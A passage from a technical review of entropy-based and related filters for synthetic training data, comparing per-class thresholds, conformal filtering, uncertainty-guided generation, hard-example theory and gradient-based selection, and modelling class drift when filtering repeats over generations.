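| ResNet50 | 78.7% | 52% |
| Vision transformer | 67.0% | 31% |

Less accurate classifiers kept fewer images, so developers with weak classifiers, who may most need extra data, would get the least of it.

Dividing entropy by ln C gives every dataset the same range, but a given threshold is still less strict when there are more classes. With 20 classes, as in the OfficeHome and DomainNet tests, a threshold of 0.3 corresponds to an ordinary entropy of 0.90, so an even split between two classes, with an entropy of 0.69, passes. With the seven classes of PACS, the limit is 0.58 and the same split fails. The label check can also accept a near-even split, because the intended label needs only a tiny lead to be the top class.

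When a filter keeps a fixed share of the samples, only their order matters, so an overconfident classifier does less damage as long as it ranks them well. The developer also knows in advance how large the training set will be. But somebody has to guess how many samples are good. If 95 of 100 images are good, keeping half discards at least 45 good ones. If 90 of 100 papillon images show butterflies, keeping half retains at least 40 butterflies, however good the ranking is.

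Tong and colleagues combined a fixed cut-off with a fixed number of images. For each place in the training set, the server generates up to 50 candidates and stops at the first that passes. If none passes, it keeps the best of the 50, giving priority to images with the right predicted class. With a threshold of 0.3, only 10 of 3,840 places on DomainNet reached the limit. The filtering took extra computing time because the server generated about 8,500 images to keep 3,840.

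### One threshold or one per class

A model may be more uncertain about one class than another, even when its predictions for both are equally good. A single threshold then removes too many examples of the more uncertain class.

In *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering*, Stoisser, Phillips and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case of this while creating training data for a language model. The task was to predict whether suppressing one gene increases another gene's activity, decreases it or does neither. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 48,000 explanations, each ending in one of the three answers.

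Their uncertainty score, CoCoA, multiplies two quantities instead of using class entropy. The first is how much an explanation differs in meaning from eight others the model wrote for the same question. The second is the explanation's perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own wording a low probability.

To compare ways of filtering, they kept a tenth of the explanations and checked the answers against laboratory results.

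| Explanations kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All | 22% |
| A random 10% | 22% |
| The most certain 10% overall | 16% |
| The most certain 10% for each answer | 25% |

A single threshold did worse than random selection because it removed most of the "no change" answers. Among questions whose correct answer was "no change", the share with that answer fell from 19% to 6%. Yet "no change" was by far the most reliable answer, correct about nine times in ten, while the other two were correct only about one time in ten. The score was useful for comparing explanations that gave the same answer but misleading when the answers differed.

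The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the same paper elsewhere gives the full set's accuracy as 42% rather than 22%, without explaining the difference. The figures also describe the answers each filter kept, not the accuracy of models trained on them.

A separate threshold for each class keeps the classes balanced, but keeping the same share of images from every class assumes that the generator is equally good at all of them. For a class like "papillon", where most of the images may be wrong, a strict cut-off that replaces rejected images is safer, because the filter can reject nearly everything until the generator produces better images.

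### Which model does the scoring

In the 2023 study, the classifier that learned from the samples also scored them. This needs few extra resources, but it can let the classifier's confident mistakes into its own training data. A separate scoring model with different weaknesses may catch some of these mistakes. If that model also stays fixed, the classifier's errors cannot affect which samples pass, which removes one possible source of harmful feedback.

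CLIP is a popular choice for filtering because it needs no training on the task, but it is not always independent of the generator. Tong and colleagues used the same CLIP image encoder to guide the generator and to filter the results, so a flaw in the encoder could affect both steps.

CLIP's probabilities also depend on the wording of the texts. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARPRT* that a phrase like "an aerial view of" suits an airport but not an apple, so they combine several phrasings and weight them differently for each class. A filter that uses a single phrasing for every class may measure more uncertainty in some classes merely because the phrasing suits them badly.

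The threshold also depends on a less visible setting, the scale of the similarities. CLIP measures the similarity between an image and a text on a scale from −1 to 1, and software normally multiplies this by a constant of around 100 before applying the softmax. Without the constant, the probabilities would be so even that, with 20 classes, normalized entropy could never fall below about 0.84, and every image would fail a threshold of 0.3. Tong and colleagues' published formula omits the constant, although their software must have used one for any images to pass. Anyone who borrows their threshold would need to use the same constant.

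### Thresholds with a guarantee

Most developers find a threshold by grid search, which takes many training runs and does not guarantee the quality of the samples that pass.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can provide such an assurance. Wu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) adapted it to filtering in *Filtering with Confidence*. They generate several variants of each real example and have two quality scores: a trusted one that takes too many resources to use everywhere, and one that takes fewer resources but can be wrong. A variant counts as bad if its trusted score is below a chosen level.

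The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside some real examples for calibration, and give all their variants both scores.
2. For each calibration example, find the lowest cut-off on the cheap score that lets through no more than ρ bad variants. With ρ = 0, it must let through none.
3. Sort these cut-offs and pick one that is high enough for a share 1 − α of the examples. With 100 examples and α = 0.1, this is the 91st from the bottom.
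4. Apply that cut-off to the variants of all the other examples.

The guarantee holds because, if a new example comes from the same source as the 100 calibration examples, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to have any rank among the 101. There is therefore at least a 91/101 chance, or just over 90%, that this cut-off is no higher than the 91st calibration cut-off, in which case the filter lets through no bad variants of the new example. This holds even if the low-compute score is poor, although the cut-off will then be so high that few variants pass.

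The guarantee limits how often an example contributes bad variants, but it doesn't limit the share of the final training set that is bad. Suppose there are 1,000 real examples, and the filter keeps one variant from each of 200 examples and none from the rest. If 100 of those variants are bad, the guarantee holds because 90% of the examples contributed no bad variants. But half of the synthetic training set is bad.

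It also depends on the calibration examples and the new ones being independent draws from the same distribution. If the generator or the scoring classifier changes after calibration, the developer has to calibrate again. The trusted score must also be accurate. In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, with descriptions of medical symptoms, the trusted score came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheap score from the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the guarantee was only as good as the larger model's scores. Even when the guarantee holds, the filtered data may not make a classifier more accurate.

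If every example has the same cut-off, the failures may all fall on the hardest ones. Wu and colleagues therefore also used a conditional version, which gives each real example its own cut-off, based mainly on calibration examples that resemble it. No method can guarantee an exact error rate for every example without further assumptions, so the guarantee here is approximate and applies to groups of similar examples. Users can estimate the error in this approximation.

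They tested both versions on photographs of Arctic foxes and toucans. They covered 70% of each training image and had the image generator DALL·E 2 fill in the missing part. As deliberately bad samples, they added covered images without filling them in. The low-compute score was the distance between a small classifier's predicted probability and 0.5. With only two classes, this ranks images exactly as entropy does, so the experiment is in effect a test of entropy filtering. The trusted score came from CLIP.

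| Training data | Number of images | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 173 | 78.6 ± 2.3 |
| All generated images added | 3,631 | 80.2 ± 0.6 |
| Ordinary threshold | 897 | 80.4 ± 3.6 |
| Conformal, one cut-off | 1,335 | 76.3 ± 5.5 |
| Conformal, conditional | 1,917 | 82.3 ± 1.8 |

The ordinary threshold did no better than keeping every synthetic image. The conformal filter with a single cut-off had the simplest guarantee but the worst accuracy, lower than training on real images alone. The conditional version did best, but its 2.1-point lead over no filter is only suggestive, given five runs and this much variation.

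The results may be weak partly because the score ignores the intended label. A picture of a fox gets a high score if the classifier is sure it shows a toucan. The "bad" images may also have done little harm. Adding all of them along with the good ones raised accuracy by 1.6 points, perhaps because the uncovered 30% still showed part of the right animal.

The conditional filter also did well on four datasets in which one class is rare, where the score measured similarity to real examples of that class instead of entropy. The outcome measure was F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of rare cases a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. An ordinary threshold improved F1 by at most 0.012 over unfiltered data, while the conditional filter, which adapts the threshold to each example, improved it by 0.005 to 0.098. The largest gain was in detecting credit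 card fraud, where real data alone gave an F1 of 0.732, unfiltered synthetic data lowered it to 0.709, and the conditional filter raised it to 0.807.

### A filter that may keep the wrong samples

*Data-Free Federated Class Incremental Learning with Diffusion-Based Generative Memory* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an entropy filter that appears to work backwards. Clients learn new classes over time but are not allowed to store old data, so each client trains a diffusion model to generate images of the earlier classes. Because the generator does not take a class as input, the previous version of the shared classifier labels each image with its top class. Checking the label against that classifier's prediction would be useless because the two always match, so only the classifier's uncertainty can reveal a bad sample.

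Wang and colleagues want to discard images with low-confidence labels. They define entropy with the usual formula, under which a high value means high uncertainty, but then write that higher entropy indicates greater confidence. Their rule sorts the images from highest to lowest entropy and keeps the top share. Taken literally, it keeps the images with the least certain labels.

Yet they report that the filter helped. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy over the stages of learning was 55.7% without the filter. It was 57.1% when they kept 90% of the images, 56.9% with 80%, 56.5% with 70%, and 56.2% with 50%. The generator made extra images to replace those discarded, so the training set stayed the same size.

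The mistake may be only in the text. If the software sorted the images by Σ p log p, leaving out the minus sign, the most certain images would come first and the filter would do what its designers intended. Or the software may have followed the written rule, and removing the most certain tenth of the images may have helped because the classifier had little to learn from them. Chance could also explain much of the difference. Each of these figures comes from a single run, and three runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so a gap of 1.4 points is weak evidence for any rule.

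Readers cannot tell from the paper alone which rule produced the numbers, so the numbers are not evidence for or against entropy filtering. If the paper had reported the average confidence of the kept and discarded samples, readers could have seen whether the filter was reversed.

### Filters that made little difference

Some filters remove images that look unlike real ones, regardless of how certain a classifier is about them. Experiments with these filters test the general idea that removing flawed samples improves training, but not the use of entropy to find those samples.

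Noriega Cedeño (2026), in *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, trained twelve GANs, one for each combination of diagnosis and viewing direction. The filter compared scans using features computed by a standard image network, and rejected any synthetic scan that was further from the centre of the real scans than 97.5% of the real scans were. This removed 8% of the synthetic scans. A second step picked a varied selection from the rest.

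The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, with one or two synthetic scans for every real one.

| Classifier | Real only | One, unfiltered | One, filtered | Two, unfiltered | Two, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 80.7 | 80.3 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Small convolutional network | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 94.7 |
| MobileViTV2 | 94.2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 94.7 |

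Filtering lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons, usually by a few tenths of a point or less. The paper's main positive result is that adding filtered synthetic scans to the real ones improved MobileViTV2 by about one point, a statistically significant gain. But unfiltered scans also produced a significant improvement. With one synthetic scan per real one, the filter added only 0.07 points, so the benefit came from the synthetic scans rather than the filtering.

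Félix, Dehban and Ventura (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection*, got a similar result on a different task, object detection, which requires locating the objects in a picture as well as naming them. They took 200 real images from each of six datasets, repainted individual objects with an image generator, and added 50, 100 or 200 of the edited images to the training set. Their filter checked that each edit stayed within its intended area, left no obvious seam and changed enough pixels. It also limited how many edited images could come from the same original.

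Filtering improved the detector in 7 of 18 comparisons and made it worse in 11. A fair coin would give seven or fewer heads in 18 tosses about 24% of the time, so this looks more like no effect than harm. On the Robotmaster dataset, too few images passed the filter to meet the quotas, so unfiltered images filled 95 of the 350 places.

Félix and colleagues also tested whether more realistic sets of images improved the detector more. They found almost no correlation (−0.003) between a set's fidelity, measured by precision, and the change in the detector's performance. They compared only 18 overlapping sets, but the result agrees with other evidence that removing unrealistic images does not necessarily help a model learn.

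### What a fair test needs

A test of a filter should compare training on filtered synthetic data with training on unfiltered synthetic data and with training on real data alone. The MRI study would have seemed to favour filtering if it had left out the unfiltered scans. The comparison with real data alone is still necessary because a filter may reduce the harm from synthetic samples without making them worth adding.

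Comparing the filtered set with a random subset of the same size separates the effect of the samples' quality from that of their number. Stoisser and colleagues made this comparison when they trained a smaller language model, Qwen3-32B, on their biological explanations. The most certain 10% for each answer gave an accuracy of 57%, compared with 52% for all the explanations and 48% for a random 10%. The filter's advantage was therefore nine points over the random subset, but only five over the full set, which was ten times larger. The random subset should have the same number of samples per class as the filtered one, since otherwise a change in the balance of classes could explain the difference.

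Every version should also train for the same number of steps. Otherwise, a larger training set brings extra training, as it did in Kua and Song's experiments. Noriega Cedeño avoided this with MobileViTV2 by fixing the number of steps and the batch size, and replacing part of each batch with synthetic scans.

When effects are small, experiments need several runs with different random seeds. On Robotmaster, adding 50 unfiltered images lowered the detector's score by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.34, so a single run could have shown a large gain or a large loss.

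The experimenter should choose the threshold on real validation images and use the test images only once. Tong and colleagues compared thresholds by their test accuracy, which makes the chosen threshold look slightly better than it is. The test images must also be absent from the training data. Noriega Cedeño found 104 test images among the training images of a public dataset and removed them from the training set.

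The table shows which comparisons each study made. An equal-sized comparison is between filtered samples and the same number of unfiltered or randomly chosen ones.

| Study | Unfiltered samples | Equal-sized comparison | Real data only | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | 3 for the full method |
| Wu and colleagues, foxes and toucans | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| Stoisser and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Not stated |
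| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only with other methods | 1 |
| Al Rayhan | No | No | Yes | Not stated |
| Noriega Cedeño | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Félix and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

The two studies that made all three comparisons and repeated their runs did not filter by entropy. Among the others, the experiment with foxes and toucans comes closest to testing entropy on its own, and its ordinary threshold gained 0.2 points over no filter. An experimenter could learn more by repeating the DomainNet test with two extra runs, one with only the label check and one with only the entropy threshold.

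## What is lost when uncertain samples are discarded

The filters in these experiments discard uncertain samples, but a classifier can learn a great deal from them. When a generated image has the correct label, its training signal is fifty times as strong if the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.5 as it is at 0.99, yet an entropy filter is more likely to discard the image at 0.5. Discarding it makes sense if it is a smudge, but loses a good example if it is a genuine four that looks a little like a nine. Some researchers have therefore sought out uncertain samples instead.

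### Generating uncertain samples on purpose

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, trained classifiers on synthetic images alone and steered the generator towards images with high entropy. At each denoising step, a diffusion model moves the unfinished image xₜ in a direction that makes it more probable for the requested class y. Their method, Deliberate Practice, adds a second term to that direction:

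∇ log p(xₜ | y) + ω ∇H(x̂₀)

Here x̂₀ is the generator's current estimate of the finished image, H is the classifier's predictive entropy for that estimate, and ω sets the strength of the guidance. With ω = 0 the generator works as usual, and with a positive ω it produces images the classifier is less certain about. This is roughly equivalent to generating images without guidance and keeping each one with a probability proportional to exp(ωH).

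Training starts on a set of ordinary generated images. The program measures the classifier's accuracy on real validation images at regular intervals. When accuracy has not improved for a set number of checks, the program uses the current classifier to guide the generation of a new batch of images and adds them to the training set. This cycle repeats until a final phase, in which the learning rate falls and no new images are added.

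The table compares Deliberate Practice with training on real images and with the best earlier results that Askari-Hemmat and colleagues list for training on synthetic images. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Training images | Number of images | Training steps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Synthetic, generated in advance | 6.5 million | 635,000 | 73.3 |
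| ImageNet-100 | Deliberate Practice | 1.9 million | 100,000 | 74.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | Real | 130,000 | 100,000 | 88.5 |
| ImageNet | Synthetic, generated in advance | 64 million | 315,000 | 54.0 |
| ImageNet | Deliberate Practice | 9.1 million | 200,000 | 55.1 |
| ImageNet | Real | 1.3 million | 200,000 | 82.6 |

In a more controlled comparison, with the same number of training steps, 400,000 images from Deliberate Practice matched 3 million ordinary synthetic images on ImageNet-100. On the full ImageNet, 640,000 did better than 13 million. The method therefore needs far fewer images, but it leaves most of the gap to real data in place. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs, its ImageNet-100 classifier scored 66.3%, below the 72.3% of the one trained on 6.5 million ordinary synthetic images. On sketches, it scored 52.0%, ahead of both that classifier (42.0%) and the one trained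 on real photographs (37.1%).

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also found that the difficulty of an image changes during training. The classifier's error on images it got wrong when they were added had been lower earlier in training. An entropy score can therefore go out of date. Pooladzandi and colleagues applied their filter only once, halfway through training.

### How much uncertainty is too much

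Unlike ordinary generation, Deliberate Practice adds images during training and favours uncertain ones. A simpler experiment on ImageNet-100 isolates the effect of uncertainty, using almost the reverse of an entropy filter. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues trained a classifier on 130,000 ordinary images for 17,000 steps. They then generated a pool of further images, added the 130,000 with the highest entropy, and trained for another 33,000 steps. The pool ranged from 130,000 images, all of which were added, to 2.4 million, of which only the most uncertain 5% were added.

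Accuracy rose at first as the pool grew, then fell. Guiding the generator towards high entropy also helped in moderation but hurt when the guidance was strong. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues think the likely cause is "harmful outliers", high-entropy images that are bad for training. This is plausible because smudges and ambiguous objects should become more common as entropy rises, but the experiment does not establish it. The most uncertain 5% may also have been less varied.

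A strict entropy filter would have discarded many of the images that raised accuracy, but the later fall in accuracy supports a lenient filter that removes only the most uncertain images. The experiment didn't include a run on the most certain images, so it didn't measure how much accuracy an ordinary entropy filter would have lost. The best policy for this generator and classifier may have been to discard both the most certain and the most uncertain images.

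Guidance produces uncertain images with less computation than selection does. A guided image takes 1.82 times as long to generate as an ordinary one, but selecting from a pool of 2.4 million means generating about 18 images for each one kept. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues estimate that guidance reached similar accuracy with a fifth of the computation.

### When to keep easy samples and when to keep hard ones

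*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) gives a theory of when each policy is best in the simplest case, a linear classifier with two classes. Each example is a list of independent Gaussian features, and its true class depends on which side of a flat boundary it falls. A labeller assigns the training labels using a second boundary, which may be tilted away from the true one, and a selector uses a third to select which examples to keep.

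The angle between two boundaries determines the share of examples on which they disagree. For example, a labeller whose boundary is 18 degrees off mislabels 18/180, or 10%, of the examples. An example is hard if it lies close to the selector's boundary and easy if it lies far away. For a two-class softmax classifier with a linear score, entropy falls steadily with distance from the boundary, so keeping the easy examples amounts to entropy filtering.

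Fitting the classifier with squared loss makes it possible to calculate its exact error in the limit of many examples and many features. The main theorem in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* applies when data is plentiful, the share of examples kept is fixed, and the selector is nearly perfect. Under these conditions, it is best to keep the hardest examples if nearly all the labels are correct, and the easiest if the labeller's boundary is tilted. In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) works out how many examples to keep and adds the case of scarce data.

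| Examples | Labels | Selector | Best examples to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far more than features | Correct | Accurate | The hardest, about twice as many as there are features |
| Far more than features | Systematically wrong | Accurate | The easiest |
| Far fewer than features | Correct | Accurate | The easiest 54% |
| Far fewer than features | Correct | Uninformative | All of them |

Label quality matters because a labeller with a tilted boundary makes most of its errors close to the true boundary. If the labeller gets 10% of the labels wrong and a selector ranks the examples perfectly by difficulty, about 20% of the labels in the hardest half are wrong, compared with only 0.3% in the easiest half. Hard examples give the most information about the boundary's exact position, but they are also the most likely to be mislabelled.

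As an example of how large the effect can be, the error rates below are calculated from Dohmatob's formulas with 10,000 examples, 100 features and a perfect selector. They are approximate because the formulas are exact only in the limit.

| Examples kept | Error, all labels correct | Error, 10% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| Easiest half | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Hardest half | 1.0% | 8.6% |
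| Hardest 200 | 0.3% | 12.3% |

When the labels are correct, training on the hardest 200 examples gives about a ninth of the error of the full set, while training on the easiest half brings no improvement. When some labels are wrong, training on the easiest half removes three-quarters of the error. Training on the hardest 200 then does worse than training on the full set, because nearly half of their labels are wrong.

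Suppose instead that the selector shares the labeller's mistakes because both have the same tilted boundary. The label and the decision to keep an example then depend on the same score, and neither contains any information about where the true boundary is. In the worked case, the error stays between 10.0% and 10.3% under all four rules. The SVHN model resembles this case because its sampler and filter use the same scores.

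When data are scarce, keeping only the easiest examples makes little difference. With 100 times as many features as examples, the formulas give an error of about 47.1% when training on the easiest 54% of examples and 47.5% when training on all of them, compared with 50% for guessing.

Dohmatob also corrects a detail of the earlier theory. The best examples to keep are those in a thin band slightly away from the boundary, rather than the ones closest to it. In the worked case, this would lower the error from 0.27% to 0.23%.

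Dohmatob and colleagues tested the main prediction on ImageNet photographs. They trained a model on part of the dataset, used it to assign pseudo-labels, and trained a new classifier on either the easy or the hard examples. Keeping the easy examples worked better when the first model had learned from 160,000 images. With 1.2 million, keeping the hard examples worked better and came close to the result of training on the true labels. The switch matches the prediction, but the experiment does not separate its causes, because the larger dataset also produced a better labeller. The same model also assigned the labels and selected the examples, whereas the theorem assumes a selector that is nearly perfect even when the labeller is not.

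The theory does not account for low-fidelity samples, because it assumes every input is a perfect sample of real data. Hard examples therefore always have a correct label in the theory, although a poorly generated sample may not have one. The large benefit of hard examples may also depend partly on the squared loss, which penalises a classifier for scoring an easy example too far on the correct side. Cross-entropy already gives such examples almost no weight, so selecting hard examples might help an ordinary classifier less than the table suggests.

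Even so, the theory explains the experiment with the pool of 2.4 million images reasonably well. If most of the generator's labels were correct, moderately uncertain images would help, but wrong labels would be common enough among the most uncertain images to outweigh the benefit.

Checking the label can make hard samples safer to train on. The theory also covers a selector that keeps an example only if the selector's own prediction matches the training label. If the selector is perfect, every label that passes is correct, however close the example is to the boundary. The label check of Tong and colleagues, used without an entropy threshold, would be a simple version of this selector for generated images.

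### Training less on confident predictions

In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) blame overconfidence for the decline of language models that train on their own output. They found that a small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, gave higher probabilities to text it had generated than to text it had not seen. Training on the generated text raises its probabilities further and makes rarer words and phrases less likely.

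Their remedy is truncated cross-entropy. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the new loss is zero for any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold:

loss = −log p if p ≤ 0.9, and 0 if p > 0.9

Excluding examples above a probability threshold is almost the reverse of Al Rayhan's filter for handwritten characters, which kept only the images above one. Focal loss was also tried as a softer version of this exclusion. It shrinks the loss gradually as the probability rises.

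In a simple model of repeated sampling, a generator produces numbers from a Gaussian, and each round of retraining shrinks their variance by 10%. Removing the middle tenth of the numbers before retraining raises the variance by about 11%, which offsets the loss. Removing more makes the variance grow from round to round, so the threshold must be chosen carefully. Removing the tenth furthest from the centre instead cuts the variance by about 38%. The least probable numbers stand in for uncertain samples here, but a classifier's entropy is a different measure, so these percentages do not apply to an entropy filter.

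In each of the experiment's six stages, new text written by people was added to the training data, and the latest model regenerated all the earlier text. By the last stage, about 15% of the training text was written by people. In one test, the models chose between true and false continuations of passages from the first part of the training text. With ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy fell below 75% between the first and second generations. With truncated cross-entropy, this took about three generations, 2.3 times as long, although the paper's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times.

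After five rounds on Wikipedia text, LLaMA averaged 61.1% on three language tests with truncated cross-entropy and 59.4% with ordinary cross-entropy. Truncated cross-entropy was already ahead, by 67.8% to 65.9%, before any synthetic text entered the training set, so on this measure it seems to have improved training in general without slowing the decline. The results still suggest that a model can do without much of the training signal from its most confident predictions.

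### Starting from uncertain real images

A human-labelled photograph usually has the right label even when the classifier is unsure how to classify it. Two methods therefore look for difficult examples among real images, where wrong labels are less likely, and then generate new training data based on them.

Röhrich, Gleißner and colleagues (2026), in *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest*, worked on semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. For each street photograph, they averaged the model's entropy over the area of each labelled class, such as "bus" or "road". They kept enough of the most uncertain classes to cover at least 10% of the image and had an image generator repaint everything else, so that a difficult bus, for example, appeared in a new street. The training loss ignored the repainted pixels, so they needed no labels.

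They tested this on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, using a tenth of its training images. The score is the overlap between predicted and true areas, divided by their combined area and averaged over the classes.

| Part of each image kept | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No repainted images | 69.6 |
| Most confident classes | 70.1 ± 0.4 |
| Random square | 70.5 ± 0.4 |
| Random classes | 70.6 ± 0.2 |
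| Most uncertain classes | 71.7 ± 0.5 |
| Most uncertain classes, nothing repainted | 70.1 ± 0.1 |

Keeping uncertain areas worked better than keeping random ones, and keeping confident areas worked worse. The new surroundings also mattered, since training on the uncertain areas in their original setting gained only 0.5 points. Two more rounds, each using the improved model to choose the areas, raised the score to 72.2%. Rare classes gained the most, with "bus" rising from 56.8% to 68.8%.

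Uncertain areas were useful here because people had labelled them, and protecting the labels was essential. When Röhrich and colleagues also trained on the repainted pixels and skipped the step that restores the kept pixels exactly, the score fell to 69.1%, slightly below the result without synthetic images.

In *GenDataAgent*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to whole images. They rank the real training images by the probability the classifier gives to the correct class and pick those with the lowest. A language model rewrites each image's caption to change the scene slightly, and Stable Diffusion generates new images from the rewritten captions. The classifier trains on these and all the real images, and the process repeats with a new ranking.

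They also tried ranking the real images by entropy. The table shows percent accuracy on datasets of pets, birds (CUB and Birdsnap), flowers and food, and on ImageNet-100.

| Real images used as a starting point | Pets | CUB | Flowers | Birdsnap | Food | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, real data only | 93.6 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 73.0 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| Highest entropy | 94.6 | 83.2 | 91.0 | 73.6 | 86.9 | 89.4 |
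| Lowest probability of the correct class | 94.7 | 83.9 | 91.0 | 74.5 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

Entropy was never the better criterion, although the differences were below one point. A likely reason is that entropy ignores the label, so it misses photographs that the classifier confidently gets wrong and could learn much from.

Li and colleagues still filter the generated images, but they use variation in pixel influence instead of certainty. They save the classifier at three points in training and measure how much each pixel's influence on the score of the intended class varies between the saved versions. They discard images with little variation, because these tend to be outliers. Adding this filter to the rest of the method raised accuracy by 0.9 points on Flowers and Birdsnap, and by 0.2 points or less on the other four datasets.

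### Selecting samples by usefulness

A more direct approach is to estimate whether training on a synthetic sample would improve predictions on real data. Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, do this with a method called FROST. A small training step on a synthetic sample lowers the loss on real data by approximately

step size × (gradient on real data · gradient on the synthetic sample)

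FROST defines a sample's utility as the dot product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. It uses only the last layer's gradients in image classifiers to limit computation, and it averages the real gradient over many training steps to reduce noise.

Utility can distinguish between samples with similar entropy. A sample that the classifier confidently gets right has a gradient near zero, so its utility is near zero. A clear "one" labelled "seven" has a large gradient that usually opposes the gradient of the real images, which makes its utility negative. An uncertain sample can have high or low utility, depending on whether its label fits the patterns in the real data. An entropy filter would keep the first two samples and discard the third.

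FROST compares the average utility of each batch of synthetic samples with that of recent batches. It keeps the whole batch if the average is between 0.025 standard deviations below the recent mean and one standard deviation above it. Otherwise, it removes the quarter of the samples with the lowest utility, along with any whose utility is extremely high.

Utility has an upper limit because the formula holds only for small steps, and a sample with a very large gradient can have high utility and still push the classifier too far. Wu and colleagues tested the limit by training copies of one partly trained classifier on batches of low, middling or high utility. High-utility batches gave the best accuracy early on, but after 30 steps accuracy was 57.2% with those batches and 59.9% with the middling ones.

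The main image test used CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18, with about four synthetic images for every real one. Each selection method discarded the same share of the synthetic images, about a quarter. The table gives accuracy in percent for three image generators.

| Synthetic images used | FLUX.1 | SANA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.04 | 76.04 | 76.04 |
| All | 80.31 | 79.32 | 79.46 |
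| Random selection | 80.33 | 79.61 | 79.34 |
| DS3 | 80.01 | 79.77 | 79.44 |
| Covariance matching | 79.92 | 79.21 | 79.21 |
| InfoBatch | 79.84 | 78.94 | 79.24 |
| OrderDP | 80.36 | 79.71 | 79.66 |
| FROST | 80.89 | 79.97 | 80.60 |

DS3 and covariance matching select images whose features resemble those of real images. InfoBatch discards some low-loss samples, and OrderDP favours high-loss ones. With the three generators, FROST beat random selection by 0.56, 0.36 and 1.26 points. No other method beat random selection by more than 0.32 points, and InfoBatch and covariance matching did worse than random selection with all three generators. Discarding a random quarter of the images changed accuracy by up to 0.3 points, so FROST's lead is clear only for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The comparison doesn't include an entropy filter.

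Most of the benefit came from adding synthetic images, which raised accuracy by 3.3 to 4.3 points before any selection. Adding synthetic examples also accounted for most of the benefit when Wu and colleagues trained a language model to turn questions into database queries. Accuracy rose from 57.1% to 64.8% with all the synthetic examples, to 65.7% with FROST selection, and to 64.1% with random selection.

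Selection mattered more when the synthetic data increased the error. In a system that predicts whether people will act on an advertisement, the synthetic examples paired real purchases and sign-ups with guesses about which advertisement had led to them. Compared with training on real data alone, adding all of these examples raised the prediction error by 0.211%, and adding them after discarding a random 70% raised it by 0.023%. FROST discarded only 36% and lowered the error by 0.096%, which Wu and colleagues consider a large change for a system this heavily optimised.

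## What happens when filtering is repeated

Most of the filters described so far were applied only once. In a feedback loop, the samples that pass the filter also train the next generator, whose output is then filtered in turn. A filter that improves the training set once may therefore do harm over many rounds, because the kinds of samples it tends to keep become more common each time. The outcome depends largely on how much real data enters each round and on what the judge, the model that scores the samples, was trained on.

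### How unequal acceptance rates compound

Suppose a generator makes two classes equally often, and a filter passes 90% of the first class and 60% of the second. The first class then makes up 60% of the filtered set. If each new generator reproduces the proportions of the filtered set it was trained on, and the acceptance rates stay the same, the odds in favour of the first class grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in every round. After ten rounds they are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the first class makes up about 98% of the data. This can happen even if every sample is realistic and correctly labelled.

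Adding real data limits the drift. If a share ρ of each training set is real and evenly balanced, the first class's share s follows

s(t + 1) = 0.5ρ + (1 − ρ) · 0.9 s(t) / (0.9 s(t) + 0.6 (1 − s(t)))

The table gives the first class's share in percent.

| Real data in each round | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 60 | 69 | 88 | 98 | 100 |
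| A tenth | 50 | 59 | 67 | 80 | 86 | 87 |
| Half | 50 | 55 | 57 | 59 | 59 | 59 |

If half the data is real, the class imbalance never gets as large as it does after one round of filtering with no real data. Making a tenth of the data real is enough to keep the second class from disappearing, but it remains rare.

The calculation assumes that the generator copies the class proportions of its training set. A developer can prevent drift between classes by requesting equal numbers of each class and keeping equal numbers after filtering, for example with per-class thresholds. But the calculation still applies to varieties within a class that nobody counts separately, such as sevens with and without a crossbar.

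It also assumes that the acceptance rates stay constant, and whether they do depends on the filter. Suppose the judge and the entropy threshold are fixed and the generator reproduces its training data perfectly. The second generator would learn only from samples below the threshold, so all of its output would pass and the classes would stay at 60% and 40%. Real generators blur details or blend classes, so they keep producing some uncertain samples for the filter to remove. A filter that keeps a fixed share of the samples discards the rest in every round, even with a perfect generator. If it keeps the half that the judge is most certain about each time, the output after ten rounds resembles roughly the most certain thousandth of the original output.

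### Selection as a tilt towards high reward

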